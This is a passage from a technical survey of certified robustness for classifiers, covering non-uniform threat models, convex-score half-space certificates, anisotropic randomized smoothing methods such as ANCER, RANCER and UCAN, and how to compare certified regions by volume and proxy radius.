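- The Mahalanobis norm, with the covariance matrix of all the training data or only of the class that the attacker wants to imitate. If the data are Gaussian, a shorter Mahalanobis length means a more plausible change.
- Separate weights for the features, which allow larger changes to features that are more strongly correlated with the label or contribute more to the prediction.
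- A mask that allows changes only to features that an attacker can actually alter.

Liu and colleagues find that the largest safe box is wide in the features that matter least to the classifier. Erdemir and colleagues do almost the reverse, allowing the largest changes in the features that matter most, because an attacker will want to change those. The two are compatible, since the safe box describes where the classifier is safe and the threat model describes where it may be attacked. But a classifier with a large safe box may still do poorly under this kind of threat model.

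#### Results against attacks

Erdemir and colleagues mainly use these sets for adversarial training. They compared them with ordinary balls at roughly equal average perturbation length on four tasks:

- EMBER, with 2,381 features of Windows programs, some of them malicious
- a collection of about 111,000 PDF files with 135 features
- German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants and 12 usable features
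- about 41,000 Twitter samples with 31 features, from spammers and legitimate users

On EMBER, the attacks added bytes to real malware without breaking it. At a perturbation length of 6.7, training with a ball stopped 86.3% of the attacks, the Mahalanobis set for harmless programs stopped 89% and the mask stopped 92%. The mask did best because it used advance knowledge of which features these attacks alter. On the PDF files, the Mahalanobis set raised the share of attacks stopped from 87.4% to 92.9%. The gains on German Credit were at most about three percentage points. On Twitter, they reached 11 points at one perturbation length, but at another the Mahalanobis set for legitimate users did slightly worse than the ball (89.1% against 89.6%). These figures cover only particular attacks, so they are not certificates.

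#### The certificate

Erdemir and colleagues also adapted an existing certificate for ReLU networks. The original replaces every ReLU with a linear approximation and then computes a lower bound on the margin between two classes. The perturbation enters this bound only through a linear function ν·δ, whose worst value over a ball is −ε‖ν‖\*. For the Mahalanobis set, the worst value is −ε√(νᵀΣν). The bounds on the hidden units need the same change, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Sensitivity in a high-variance direction now lowers the bound more, because the threat model allows larger changes there.

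Erdemir and colleagues applied the certificate to 1,000 spammers with ε = 0.3. For a network trained with balls, it certified 34.7% of the spammers against the ball and 80.2% against the Mahalanobis set. The two sets have different sizes, so these results don't establish their conclusion that non-uniform bounds certify better. They standardised the features, so each has a variance of 1. The determinant of the covariance matrix is then below 1 whenever features are correlated. The Mahalanobis set for all the training data therefore has a smaller volume than the ball with the same ε, which usually makes it easier to certify.

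The results for weighted features are harder to interpret. With the normalisation the paper describes, no weight exceeds 1, so the weighted set contains the whole ball. Any input that is safe throughout the set is therefore also safe throughout the ball. Yet the certified share more than doubled, to 72.6% or 76.8% depending on the weights. The experiment may have used a different scaling.

A fairer comparison certifies both training methods against the same set. Training with the Mahalanobis set for legitimate users instead of the ball raised the share certified against the ball from 34.7% to 43.0%, and the share certified against the Mahalanobis set from 80.2% to 81.3%, which is evidence that the training method helps.

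### Mixtures of a finite list of directions

Sometimes the likely changes can be listed individually, such as the drift of a particular sensor or the perturbations that earlier attacks found. In *Which Directions Matter?*, Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026) call such a list of directions d₁, …, d_N a dictionary. They mainly study optimisation under uncertainty, but they also apply their method to linear classifiers.

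The threat model contains every mixture δ = α₁d₁ + … + α_Nd_N with |α₁| + … + |α_N| ≤ ε. Geometrically, this is ε·conv(±dᵢ), the smallest convex shape that contains all the points εdᵢ and −εdᵢ. Let m be the margin of a linear classifier at a correctly classified input, meaning the size of its score. A mixture changes the score by

|δ·w| ≤ |α₁||d₁·w| + … + |α_N||d_N·w| ≤ ε × maxᵢ|dᵢ·w|.

The prediction is safe for all mixtures if m > ε × maxᵢ|dᵢ·w|. No better bound exists for this threat model, because putting the whole budget on the worst direction achieves the maximum. If the dictionary consists of the feature axes, the set of allowed perturbations is the 1-norm ball and the formula reduces to the usual dual-norm bound.

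In the example with weights (3, 0.3) and score 0.9, suppose the dictionary contains (0, 1) and (0.1, −1). Their products with w are 0.3 and 0, so every mixture is safe for budgets up to 3.0. Adding the direction (1, 0), whose product with w is 3, reduces the limit to 0.3, so omitting a direction can make the guaranteed budget look ten times as large as it should be.

#### Selecting directions and bounding the loss

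A long dictionary makes robust optimisation slow, since each direction adds a constraint. Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues therefore select at most B directions. They use a set T of test vectors, such as gradients or weight vectors from earlier rounds of optimisation. For each test vector s, they find the largest dot product dᵢ·s among the selected directions, or use zero if all the products are negative. Coverage is the average of these values over T. They select directions greedily, adding at each step the one that increases coverage most.

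Adding a direction helps less when the list is already long, because the directions already on it may cover the same test vectors. The greedy list therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with B directions. Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP.

A short list with good average coverage can still have a large gap for a particular vector. For a vector s, the deficit Δ(s) is the largest dᵢ·s in the whole dictionary minus the largest in the short list. If the dictionary includes the opposite of every direction, a linear classifier with weights w can lose exactly εΔ(w) more margin than the loss computed from the short list. Adding εΔ(w) to that computed loss gives a valid certificate for the full dictionary.

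In optimisation, w isn't known in advance, so the bound on the deficit has to cover all possible solutions. If every relevant vector lies within a distance η of some member of T, the short list understates the optimal worst-case cost by at most ε(D + 2η), where D is the largest deficit on T. The distance between two vectors is the largest difference between their products with any dictionary direction.

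The term 2η can make this bound loose. In a two-dimensional test with 801 test vectors, nine directions reduced the largest deficit to zero, but 2η was about 3.65, more than the deficit of 2.44 that remained with three directions. The value of η was estimated from 4,000 probe vectors, and the true value may be higher.

#### Results on frozen image features

For the image experiments, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output features of a pretrained ResNet-18 network, whose weights they kept fixed. Each classifier separated two classes from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The researchers built the dictionaries by running attacks on the features and storing the resulting directions. The greedy method reached a coverage of 0.99 with 10 directions from a dictionary of 2,000, and with 30 from a dictionary of 15,000. Random selection didn't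 reach 0.99 with 50 directions.

They estimate that random selection would need 9,208 directions from the dictionary of 2,000 and 69,075 from the dictionary of 15,000. These numbers can't be right, because their method draws directions without repeats and would reach full coverage after at most 2,000 or 15,000 draws.

The results suggest that a few directions can replace a long list, but they measure coverage rather than certified accuracy. Omitting directions can raise the certified accuracy given by the formula but never lower it, because the formula then takes the maximum over fewer terms. A short list could therefore give a high figure just because it omits the dangerous directions.

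There is little reason to shorten the list for a trained classifier, since checking all 15,000 directions takes only 15,000 inner products. The stored directions have length 1, so all mixtures with budget ε lie inside the 2-norm ball of radius ε, for which the exact condition is m > ε‖w‖₂. The dictionary offers a larger guaranteed budget only if real changes stay within its mixtures. Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the method overstates robustness if the dictionary lacks the true worst directions. The guarantee in this experiment covers changes to the features, and an attacker who edits pixels may produce feature changes that are not among the mixtures.

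### Half-spaces from convex scores

A linear classifier is safe throughout a half-space, but few tasks have linear boundaries. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, extend much of this advantage to curved boundaries by making the score a convex function. A convex function curves upwards or not at all, so its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes:

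f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ for every δ.

Suppose the classifier returns class 1 when f is positive and class 2 otherwise. If f(x) > 0, the right-hand side stays positive as long as

∇f(x)·δ > −f(x).

Every such perturbation leaves the input in class 1, and these perturbations form a half-space. Where f has a kink, the slope of any plane that touches the graph there from below can replace the gradient.

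This gives a separate bound for every direction at no extra cost. Along a unit vector u, the input can move any distance if ∇f(x)·u is zero or positive. Otherwise it can move up to f(x)/|∇f(x)·u|. By the definition of the dual norm, ∇f(x)·δ is at least −‖∇f(x)‖\* × ‖δ‖, so the half-space contains the ball of radius

R = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖\*

in any norm. The Lipschitz certificate needs a bound on the gradient at every input, whereas this one uses only the gradient at x.

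As with a linear classifier, half of all directions are safe at any distance. In most of the others, the certified distance is on the order of √d times the 2-norm radius. Pfrommer and colleagues use the tangent bound as a step in their proof and report only the radii, so their experiments don't show this gain.

For example, let f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so that class 1 is everything outside the unit circle. At (2, 0), the score is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0). The certified region is 4δ₁ > −3, which allows any move up, down or to the right, but only moves of less than 0.75 to the left, although the boundary is 1 away. The score √(x₁² + x₂²) − 1 is also convex and defines the same classifier, but with this score the method certifies the full distance of 1. The certified region therefore depends on the score as well as on the boundary.

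#### Why only one class gets the guarantee

An input in class 2 has a score of zero or less, and a certificate would have to show that the score can't rise above zero. That requires an upper bound, but a tangent plane gives only a lower bound. At the centre of the circle, for instance, the tangent plane shows only that the score is at least −1 everywhere.

Another reason is that the class 2 region of a convex score is a convex set, as Pfrommer and colleagues prove. For any point outside a closed convex set, some half-space contains the point and misses the set. For a point inside, there is usually no half-space that contains the point and lies within the set, and a bounded set like the disc can't contain any half-space.

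The designer can choose which class gets the guarantee, but this method can't provide it for both. Giving each class its own convex score doesn't help, because the difference between two convex functions is generally neither convex nor concave. With more than two classes, one sensitive class can get a certificate if its score is convex and the scores of all other classes are concave.

#### Building the network

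Pfrommer and colleagues use ReLU networks in which the weights in the first layer and on any direct connections from the input to later layers can have either sign, but all other weights are nonnegative. The final score is convex because the ReLU is convex and never decreases, and a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex.

Some tasks don't suit a convex class 2 region. If the sensitive class is a cluster and the other class forms a ring around it, no convex set contains the ring without the cluster. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore allow a feature map φ in front of the convex part g, so that the score is g(φ(x)). If φ stretches distances by at most a factor L, the certified radius is

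R = g(φ(x)) / (L × ‖∇g(φ(x))‖\*).

Their map sends x to the pair (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour of the dataset and the absolute value applies to each coordinate. L is then at most 2 for the 1-norm, √2 for the 2-norm and 1 for the max-norm. The tangent bound still gives a half-space in feature space, but the corresponding set of inputs is generally no longer a half-space.

#### Results

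They tested four two-class tasks: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, shirts and T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and malware from Malimg, a dataset that displays each program as a 512 by 512 pixel image. Moving the decision threshold can make the radii for class 1 as large as desired, but this lowers accuracy on class 2. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold so that both classes had the same accuracy.

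For the 1-norm, their radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on every task, and on Malimg they were about 100 times as large as those from randomized smoothing. For the 2-norm and the max-norm, their radii were comparable but not the best. The 1-norm radius divides the score by the largest entry of the gradient, which tends to shrink as images get larger and each pixel matters less, whereas the max-norm radius divides it by the sum of all the entries, which tends to grow.

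The certificate needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. This took 3 milliseconds per Malimg image and less than 2 milliseconds on the other tasks, while smoothing took almost two minutes and 2 to 6 seconds, respectively. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which bounds the outputs of ordinary networks, had comparable 1-norm results but took 6 to 9 seconds per check. Pfrommer and colleagues ran it on a network with only one hidden layer to keep its running time manageable.

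In Malimg, each pixel is one byte of the program, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a 1-norm radius of r covers arbitrary changes to any set of fewer than r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that this is mainly an illustration, because an attacker can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes without affecting what the program does. Their data also contained no harmless programs, which licences generally prevent researchers from sharing, so the network separated one malware family from a mixture of 24 others, with certificates for the mixture. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method distinguishes malware from legitimate software.

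Convexity also appears to reduce accuracy on harder images, though this may be avoidable. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reproduce each cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set as a weighted average of all the dog images, and vice versa. No average came close to matching its target, which means that some convex network could classify all these training images correctly. The network they trained without the feature map, however, classified only 73.4% of them correctly.

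A guarantee for one class suits tasks in which attackers only want to avoid detection. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate email, and a malware author wants a program to look harmless, but neither gains from the opposite error. The same applies to fraud detection and hate speech removal. A one-class guarantee doesn't suit tasks in which someone benefits from false alarms, for example by getting a competitor's email blocked. When the task is to tell cats from dogs, neither class is an obvious choice for protection.

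## Ellipsoid certificates from unequal noise, and how their size is compared

The boxes and half-spaces above need a network that is small or specially built. Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, and it can certify farther in directions where the noise has more variance. This follows from a change of coordinates. Choosing the noise well is harder, and so is deciding whether one certified region is better than another with a different shape.

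### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Let the noise be Gaussian with mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ. Let p, which is above one half, be a lower bound on the probability that f returns class A on a noisy copy of x. The derivation has three steps:

1. Whiten the noise. Let S be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Noise with covariance Σ can then be written as Sz, where z is standard Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction.
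2. Apply the standard result. Define a new base classifier f′(y) = f(Sy), which takes its inputs in whitened coordinates. A noisy copy of x is x + Sz = S(S⁻¹x + z), so smoothing f at x with the unequal noise is the same as smoothing f′ at S⁻¹x with standard noise. Class A has the same probability in both cases. The prediction therefore stays the same if the whitened input moves by less than r = Φ⁻¹(p).
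3. Map back. A perturbation δ of x moves the whitened input by S⁻¹δ, whose squared length is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The certified region is

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ < r², with r = Φ⁻¹(p).

This region is an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors of Σ. Each semi-axis (the distance from the centre to the surface along an axis) is r times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The change of coordinates is reversible, so the ellipsoid is the largest region that p alone can certify, just as the ball is for isotropic noise. The sampling procedure for p stays the same, except that it draws noise with covariance Σ.

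Suppose the noise has standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8 in two features, and p = 0.9. Then r = 1.282, and the semi-axes are 0.2 × 1.282 = 0.26 and 0.8 × 1.282 = 1.03. The largest disc inside the ellipse has radius 0.26. The proxy radius is the radius of the disc with the same area as the ellipse, √(0.2 × 0.8) × 1.282 = 0.51.

In practice p depends on the noise, and this determines whether unequal noise helps. The table shows three choices of noise for the linear classifier with weights (3, 0.3) and score 0.9. Smoothing with zero-mean Gaussian noise doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, so all three certificates apply to the same classifier.

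| Noise standard deviations | p | Semi-axes | Largest disc inside | Proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.28 and 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.30 and 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The product of the two standard deviations is 0.16 in every row, and every region just touches the decision boundary. Putting the larger noise in the second feature, which barely affects the score, gives a region with about 3.5 times the area of the disc, while putting it in the first feature gives a quarter of the disc's area. Even the better choice slightly shrinks the largest disc that fits inside the region.

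An ellipsoid is also symmetric about x, so it reaches as far towards the nearest boundary as directly away from it. It therefore can't match a half-space, which extends without limit away from its boundary.

#### The Lipschitz version

Eiras and colleagues, in their method ANCER, derive the same ellipsoid from the Lipschitz certificate. They score class c by Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)), as with isotropic noise, and prove that this score changes by at most 1 per unit of Mahalanobis length.

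To see why, take a direction u of length 1 in whitened coordinates. The slope of p_c along u is the average of z·u over the noise, counting only the noisy copies that f assigns to class c. Among all base classifiers with the same p_c, this average is largest for one that returns c exactly where z·u is above −Φ⁻¹(p_c), which is again a flat boundary. The average is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_c is 1 divided by the same number, so the score's slope is at most 1. Setting L = 1 in the Lipschitz certificate gives

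√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which reduces to the ellipsoid above if p_B = 1 − p_A.

Eiras and colleagues also use the Lipschitz argument to obtain an ellipsoid for noise drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, with the weighted average of the inverse covariance matrices in place of Σ⁻¹. This bound is looser because it uses the gap between the probabilities without the Φ⁻¹ transformation.

#### Uniform noise and cross-polytopes

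For the 1-norm, Eiras and colleagues use uniform noise. Feature i receives noise spread evenly between −λᵢ and λᵢ, so the noisy copies of x fill a box. If the input moves by a small distance t along feature i, the box gains a strip of width t at one end and loses one at the other. Each strip is a fraction t/(2λᵢ) of the box, so the probability of any class changes by at most that fraction. Adding up the moves along all features, a perturbation δ changes each probability by at most half of |δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d. Class A therefore stays on top as long as

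|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d < p_A − p_B.

This region is a stretched cross-polytope with corners at λᵢ(p_A − p_B) along each feature axis. To match the standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8, the λᵢ must be 0.35 and 1.39. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the corners are at 0.28 and 1.11. No corner can be farther than λᵢ, however confident the classifier is.

### Rotated ellipsoids

The ellipsoid theorem holds for any invertible covariance matrix, but ANCER uses only diagonal ones to save computation, so the axes of its ellipsoids are parallel to the feature axes. For a classifier with weights (1, 1), the safe direction is the diagonal direction (1, −1), and such an ellipse can't be elongated along it, for the same reason that a box can't.

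*RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction. Its covariance matrix is UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are the axes of the ellipsoid and the diagonal matrix D contains the variances along them. To draw noise, the method samples independent values with variances D and rotates them with U. The certified region is the set of δ satisfying δᵀ(UDUᵀ)⁻¹δ < r². The formula printed in the paper omits U, so it is correct only if δ is already in the rotated coordinates.

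A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so U has about 9.4 million entries, and optimising them for every image would take a lot of computation. Rumezhak and colleagues instead take the axes from the eigenvectors of the Hessian of the loss at x, the matrix of its second derivatives. These eigenvectors include the directions in which the loss curves most and least. The optimiser then adjusts only the 3,072 variances to maximise the proxy radius.

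Rumezhak and colleagues argue that a classifier is least robust in the directions where the loss curves most, so it needs more noise there. This would make the ellipsoid longest in those directions. In a CIFAR-10 example from Eiras and colleagues, however, a ball was nearly optimal in the two directions of highest curvature, and an ellipsoid was clearly better only in a plane that included the direction of lowest curvature. The argument matters little for the method, because the optimiser starts with equal variances and can lengthen or shorten any axis. When Rumezhak and colleagues used the Hessian's eigenvalues as the variances without further optimisation, the noise was too large and the results were worse.

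They compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with the same pretrained network:

| Measure | ANCER | RANCER |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | 75% | 81% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 43% | 48% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | 7% | 11% |
| Certified accuracy at proxy radius 0.5 | 64% | 68% |
| Certified accuracy at proxy radius 1.0 | 29% | 36% |
| Seconds per image | 7.65 | 19.1 |

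Rotation therefore adds a few percentage points but takes two and a half times the computation. The results don't show that RANCER reaches the highest certified accuracy overall. Ordinary smoothing certified only 1% of images at radius 0.5 with this network, and Eiras and colleagues report 77% at that radius for ANCER with other networks.

The Hessian calculation also takes so much memory that Rumezhak and colleagues could process only four images at a time, compared with 128 for ANCER. They also have to store a separate U for every certified image. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, U would have about 23 billion entries.

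*Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* (2022) optimises the whole covariance matrix for each input instead of fixing its axes in advance. It uses Riemannian gradient descent, which adapts gradient descent to curved spaces, so that every step produces a valid covariance matrix. The resulting axes can be better than the Hessian's, but the optimiser has to adjust millions of numbers even for a small image.

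### A theorem for any noise distribution

The whitening argument uses only one fact about Gaussian noise: that the isotropic version has a certificate. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, state the general result, which is the basis of their method UCAN. Suppose that isotropic noise z guarantees the prediction for ‖δ‖ < R in some norm, where R depends on the class probabilities. Replace z with Mz + m, where M is any invertible matrix and m is a fixed shift. The guarantee then holds for

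‖M⁻¹δ‖ < R,

with the class probabilities measured under the new noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, M is a square root of the covariance matrix. Hong and colleagues call M itself a covariance matrix and write it as Σ, which can cause confusion when comparing their formulas with those of Eiras and colleagues.

The shift m doesn't appear in the certified region. Adding the same m to every input is equivalent to replacing the base classifier f(x) with f(x + m), and the guarantee holds for every base classifier. The shift can still affect R by changing the probabilities.

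If M is diagonal with entries σᵢ, existing certificates give the following regions. The last column assumes p = 0.9.

| Noise in feature i | Certified region | Shape | Reach along feature i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σᵢ | √(Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p) | Ellipsoid | 1.28σᵢ |
| Uniform from −σᵢ to σᵢ | Σ\|δᵢ\|/σᵢ < 2p − 1 | Cross-polytope | 0.80σᵢ |
| Laplace, scale σᵢ | Σ\|δᵢ\|/σᵢ < −ln(2(1 − p)) | Cross-polytope | 1.61σᵢ |
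| Gaussian, standard deviation σᵢ | max \|δᵢ\|/σᵢ < Φ⁻¹(p)/√d | Box | 1.28σᵢ/√d |

In the table, Σ stands for a sum over all features. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The box in the last row lies inside the ellipsoid in the first row and touches it only at the corners, so it certifies no additional perturbations, but it is convenient for a max-norm threat model.

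Hong and colleagues say that their argument gives tighter certificates than the Lipschitz approach, but for Gaussian and uniform noise their formulas are the same as those of Eiras and colleagues. The advantage of their theorem is its generality. Two members of the group acknowledged the Gaussian match in an earlier version of the method, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022), where they write that their theoretical results match ANCER's and differ only in the proof.

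#### Why the ordinary radius depends on the smallest variance

To compare an unequal certificate with an ordinary one, Hong and colleagues report the largest ball inside the region. If every σᵢ is at least σ_min, dividing the coordinates of δ by the σᵢ gives a vector no longer than ‖δ‖/σ_min. The guarantee therefore covers every δ with

‖δ‖ < σ_min × R.

No ball with a larger radius fits inside the region, because a perturbation along the feature with the smallest σᵢ leaves the region at exactly this distance.

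Hong and Hong's conclusion that larger variances in other features do not affect the radius is true only if the class probabilities stay the same. In the linear example, with the first standard deviation fixed at 0.2, the radius falls from 0.30 when the second is also 0.2 to 0.28 when it is 0.8 and 0.13 when it is 4, because the extra noise lowers p from 0.93 to 0.92 and then to 0.75. Extra noise can increase the radius only by raising p, which cannot happen with a linear classifier but can with a curved boundary or a retrained network.

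#### Three ways to choose the noise

Hong and colleagues use diagonal matrices and choose their entries in three ways:

- A fixed pattern. The noise multiplier for each pixel is κD² + ι, where D is the pixel's distance from the centre of the image and κ and ι are constants. The centre, which usually contains the object, receives the least noise.
- One learned pattern for the whole dataset. A five-layer network with a constant input produces a multiplier and a shift for every pixel. The researchers train it together with the classifier.
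- A separate pattern for each image. A small convolutional network first computes the shifts from the image, and a second one computes the multipliers from the shifted image.

The training loss for the learned patterns has one term that rewards correct classification of noisy images and another that rewards large multipliers. The second term uses the smallest multiplier to increase the ordinary radius, or the average multiplier to increase the volume. A cap on the multipliers keeps the noise from growing without limit during training.

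The earlier version by Hong and Hong uses a similar network for each image but trains the smallest standard deviation to match a chosen target. It also penalises large shifts because they distort the image, though Hong and Hong expect a moderate shift to help by moving the image towards the centre of its class. In the newer version, the networks learned large shifts, apparently to compensate for the large noise.

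#### Results

With the fixed pattern, the ordinary radii improved slightly on MNIST and got worse on CIFAR-10, but the trade-off between accuracy and volume improved. The pattern learned for the whole dataset gave modest gains in radius and much larger gains in volume, and some proxy radii on MNIST reached 6. Both kinds of noise are the same for every input, so the theorem applies directly to the resulting classifier.

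Eiras and colleagues had less success with shared noise. They averaged ANCER's covariance matrices over the CIFAR-10 images and used the result for every image, but this did worse than isotropic noise. They applied the shared noise to an existing network, whereas Hong and colleagues trained the classifier and the noise together.

The largest reported gains come from using separate noise for each image. The table compares these results with the best earlier one that Hong and colleagues list at the same 2-norm radius.

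| Dataset and radius | Best earlier result | UCAN, by radius | UCAN, by proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.25 | 40% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 45% | 77% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.25 | 23% | 65% | 57% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 62% | 58% | 62% |
| ImageNet, 3.5 | 19% | 38% | 42% |

The paper's headline improvement of 182.6% is a relative increase, from 23% to 65%, or 42 percentage points. The paper also understates ANCER's result for CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, listing 34% where Eiras and colleagues report 53% with a differently trained network. UCAN's 77% would still be well ahead. All these figures depend on the noise staying fixed when an attacker changes the image. The theorem requires this, but a system that chooses noise based on the image it receives does not ensure it.

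On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the last two columns can't describe the same classifier. The proxy radius of an ellipsoid is never smaller than the radius of the largest ball inside it, so certified accuracy by proxy radius should be at least as high as certified accuracy by radius. Hong and colleagues probably trained a separate model for each column, using the two versions of the loss. The results therefore don't show how much volume a single classifier certifies beyond the ball given by its ordinary radius.

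For the 1-norm, several noise distributions were tested on CIFAR-10. Uniform noise did best at small radii, certifying 76% at radius 1.5, but it certified nothing at 2.0. Gaussian noise certified 47% at 3.5 and nothing at 4.0, where Laplace noise still certified 46%. Both drops to zero occur because the certificates have a maximum size. The isotropic noise had variance 1 and the multipliers were at most 1, so a uniform certificate couldn't exceed √3, or about 1.73. With 100,000 samples, a Gaussian certificate couldn't exceed about 3.8.

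Hong and Hong also tested certification on ImageNet images that an attacker had first changed by up to 16/255 per pixel. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 fell from 33% to 19% with isotropic noise and from 49% to 30% with their noise. The relative losses are similar, 42% and 39%, so most of the advantage under attack was already present on clean images.

The extra networks add little to the running time because they run only once, while the base classifier has to process 100,000 noisy copies. Certifying an ImageNet image took 27.43 seconds instead of 27.09.

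### Comparing regions of different shapes

Two balls in the same norm are easy to compare because the larger one contains the smaller, but ellipsoids often overlap without either containing the other. In the first example, the ellipse with semi-axes 0.26 and 1.03 has the same area as a disc of radius 0.51, but it extends beyond the disc along the second axis and falls short of it along the first.

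#### Containment and the largest ball inside

Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if both classifiers predict the same class at x and the first certificate's region strictly contains the second's. This is the safest comparison, since the superior certificate covers every perturbation the other does. But often neither certificate is superior, and a superior one may be only slightly larger.

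An ellipsoid contains a ball exactly when its shortest semi-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. The radius of the largest ball inside an ellipsoid therefore determines whether the ellipsoid contains a given ordinary certificate. This radius is also the right measure of size against an adversary limited only by a 2-norm budget.

Eiras and colleagues compared the largest ball inside each ANCER region with the balls certified by two isotropic methods, one of which also adapts its noise to each input. ANCER's ball was at least as large for 50% to 94% of test inputs, depending on the dataset and the network. The shares were higher by proxy radius, from 69% to 96%, and they cite this as further evidence that ANCER's regions contain the isotropic ones. It isn't, because proxy radius measures volume, and a region can have a larger volume than another without containing it.

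#### Volume and the proxy radius

Volume gives every bounded region a number, so any two can be ranked. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls it the natural single measure for regions of this kind. The volume of an ellipsoid in n dimensions is that of a ball of radius 1, multiplied by rⁿ and by all the standard deviations σ₁ to σₙ. Taking the n-th root and dropping the constant gives the proxy radius,

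r × (σ₁ × … × σₙ)^(1/n),

which is the geometric mean of the semi-axes. For the stretched cross-polytope, λᵢ replaces σᵢ and r is p_A − p_B. The volume is then (2r)ⁿ/n! multiplied by all the λᵢ, and the proxy radius is that of an ordinary cross-polytope with the same volume.

Proxy radii in different norms aren't comparable, because the constant relating proxy radius to volume depends on the norm. In 3,072 dimensions, a cross-polytope with a proxy radius of 1 has the same volume as a ball with a radius of about 0.024.

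Hong and colleagues note that UCAN's "alternative Lebesgue measure" is the proxy radius under another name, and that it measures size and isn't a formal guarantee. But their definition of certified accuracy treats it as a guarantee, because it requires the prediction to stay the same for every perturbation shorter than the proxy radius. This can't be right, because in the linear example with noise of 0.2 and 0.8, the proxy radius is 0.56 but the nearest boundary is only 0.30 away.

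#### Converting a gain in volume

Comparing volumes in high dimensions can make a small improvement look enormous. Since volume is proportional to the n-th power of the proxy radius, a region with 10^k times the volume has a proxy radius only 10^(k/n) times as large. This factor is the geometric mean of the gains in each dimension.

| Data | n | Gain in proxy radius if volume grows 10¹⁰⁰ times | Growth in volume if the proxy radius doubles |
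|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 34% | 10²³⁶ times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 7.8% | 10⁹²⁵ times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.15% | 10⁴⁵³¹³ times |

RANCER raised the average proxy radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.72 to 0.80. For a single image, the same 11% increase would multiply the volume by about 10¹⁴¹. Volume is therefore useful for ranking regions, but the per-dimension factor is a better guide to how much farther an input can move.

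Even that factor gives little information about any particular direction. If ten semi-axes of a CIFAR-10 ellipsoid become a thousand times as long and the others stay the same, the volume grows 10³⁰ times but the proxy radius rises by only 2.3%. This could be an important improvement if real inputs vary along those ten directions, but it is worthless if they never do.

#### Trading a dangerous direction for a harmless one

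A tenfold change in one semi-axis changes an ellipsoid's volume by the same factor, whichever direction the axis points. Suppose the shortest semi-axis points at the nearest boundary. Cutting it to a tenth also cuts the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid to a tenth. In 3,072 dimensions, however, the proxy radius falls by less than 0.1%, and making a harmless axis ten times as long restores it. An optimiser that maximises volume alone may make this trade, so Eiras and colleagues require the ellipsoid to contain the best ball found with isotropic noise.

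The two measures can differ by a factor no larger than the ratio of the longest semi-axis to the shortest. On CIFAR-10, Eiras and colleagues found that this ratio reached about 5 for some images. Reporting both the largest ball and the proxy radius for the same classifier shows much of the trade-off, but not which directions are long.

#### Units of measurement

Volume also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the second feature in the linear example is a length in millimetres and we convert it to centimetres. Its values become a tenth as large, so its weight rises from 0.3 to 3. The largest safe disc in the new units has radius 0.21, and in the old units this disc is the earlier ellipse with semi-axes 0.21 and 2.1. The change of units therefore removes the ellipse's fivefold advantage in area over the best disc, although the classifier and its safe region are the same.

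The ratio of two fixed regions' volumes is the same in any units, because changing units multiplies both volumes by the same factor. However, a region that is a ball in one set of units may be an ellipsoid in another. Isotropic noise on rescaled features is equivalent to unequal noise on the original ones, so a fair test of unequal noise should start with sensibly scaled features. Pixel values already share a common scale, but the features of tabular data often don't.

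#### Flat and unbounded regions

Some useful regions have a volume of zero or infinity. If a certificate covers only perturbations within a k-dimensional subspace, its region is flat and has zero volume in the full space. The ellipsoids of Niazi and colleagues can be flat because they take their shape from an input's nearest neighbours, and a small number of neighbours varies in only a few directions. The largest ball inside a flat region also has radius zero. One can measure k-dimensional volume instead, but only to compare regions with the same k.

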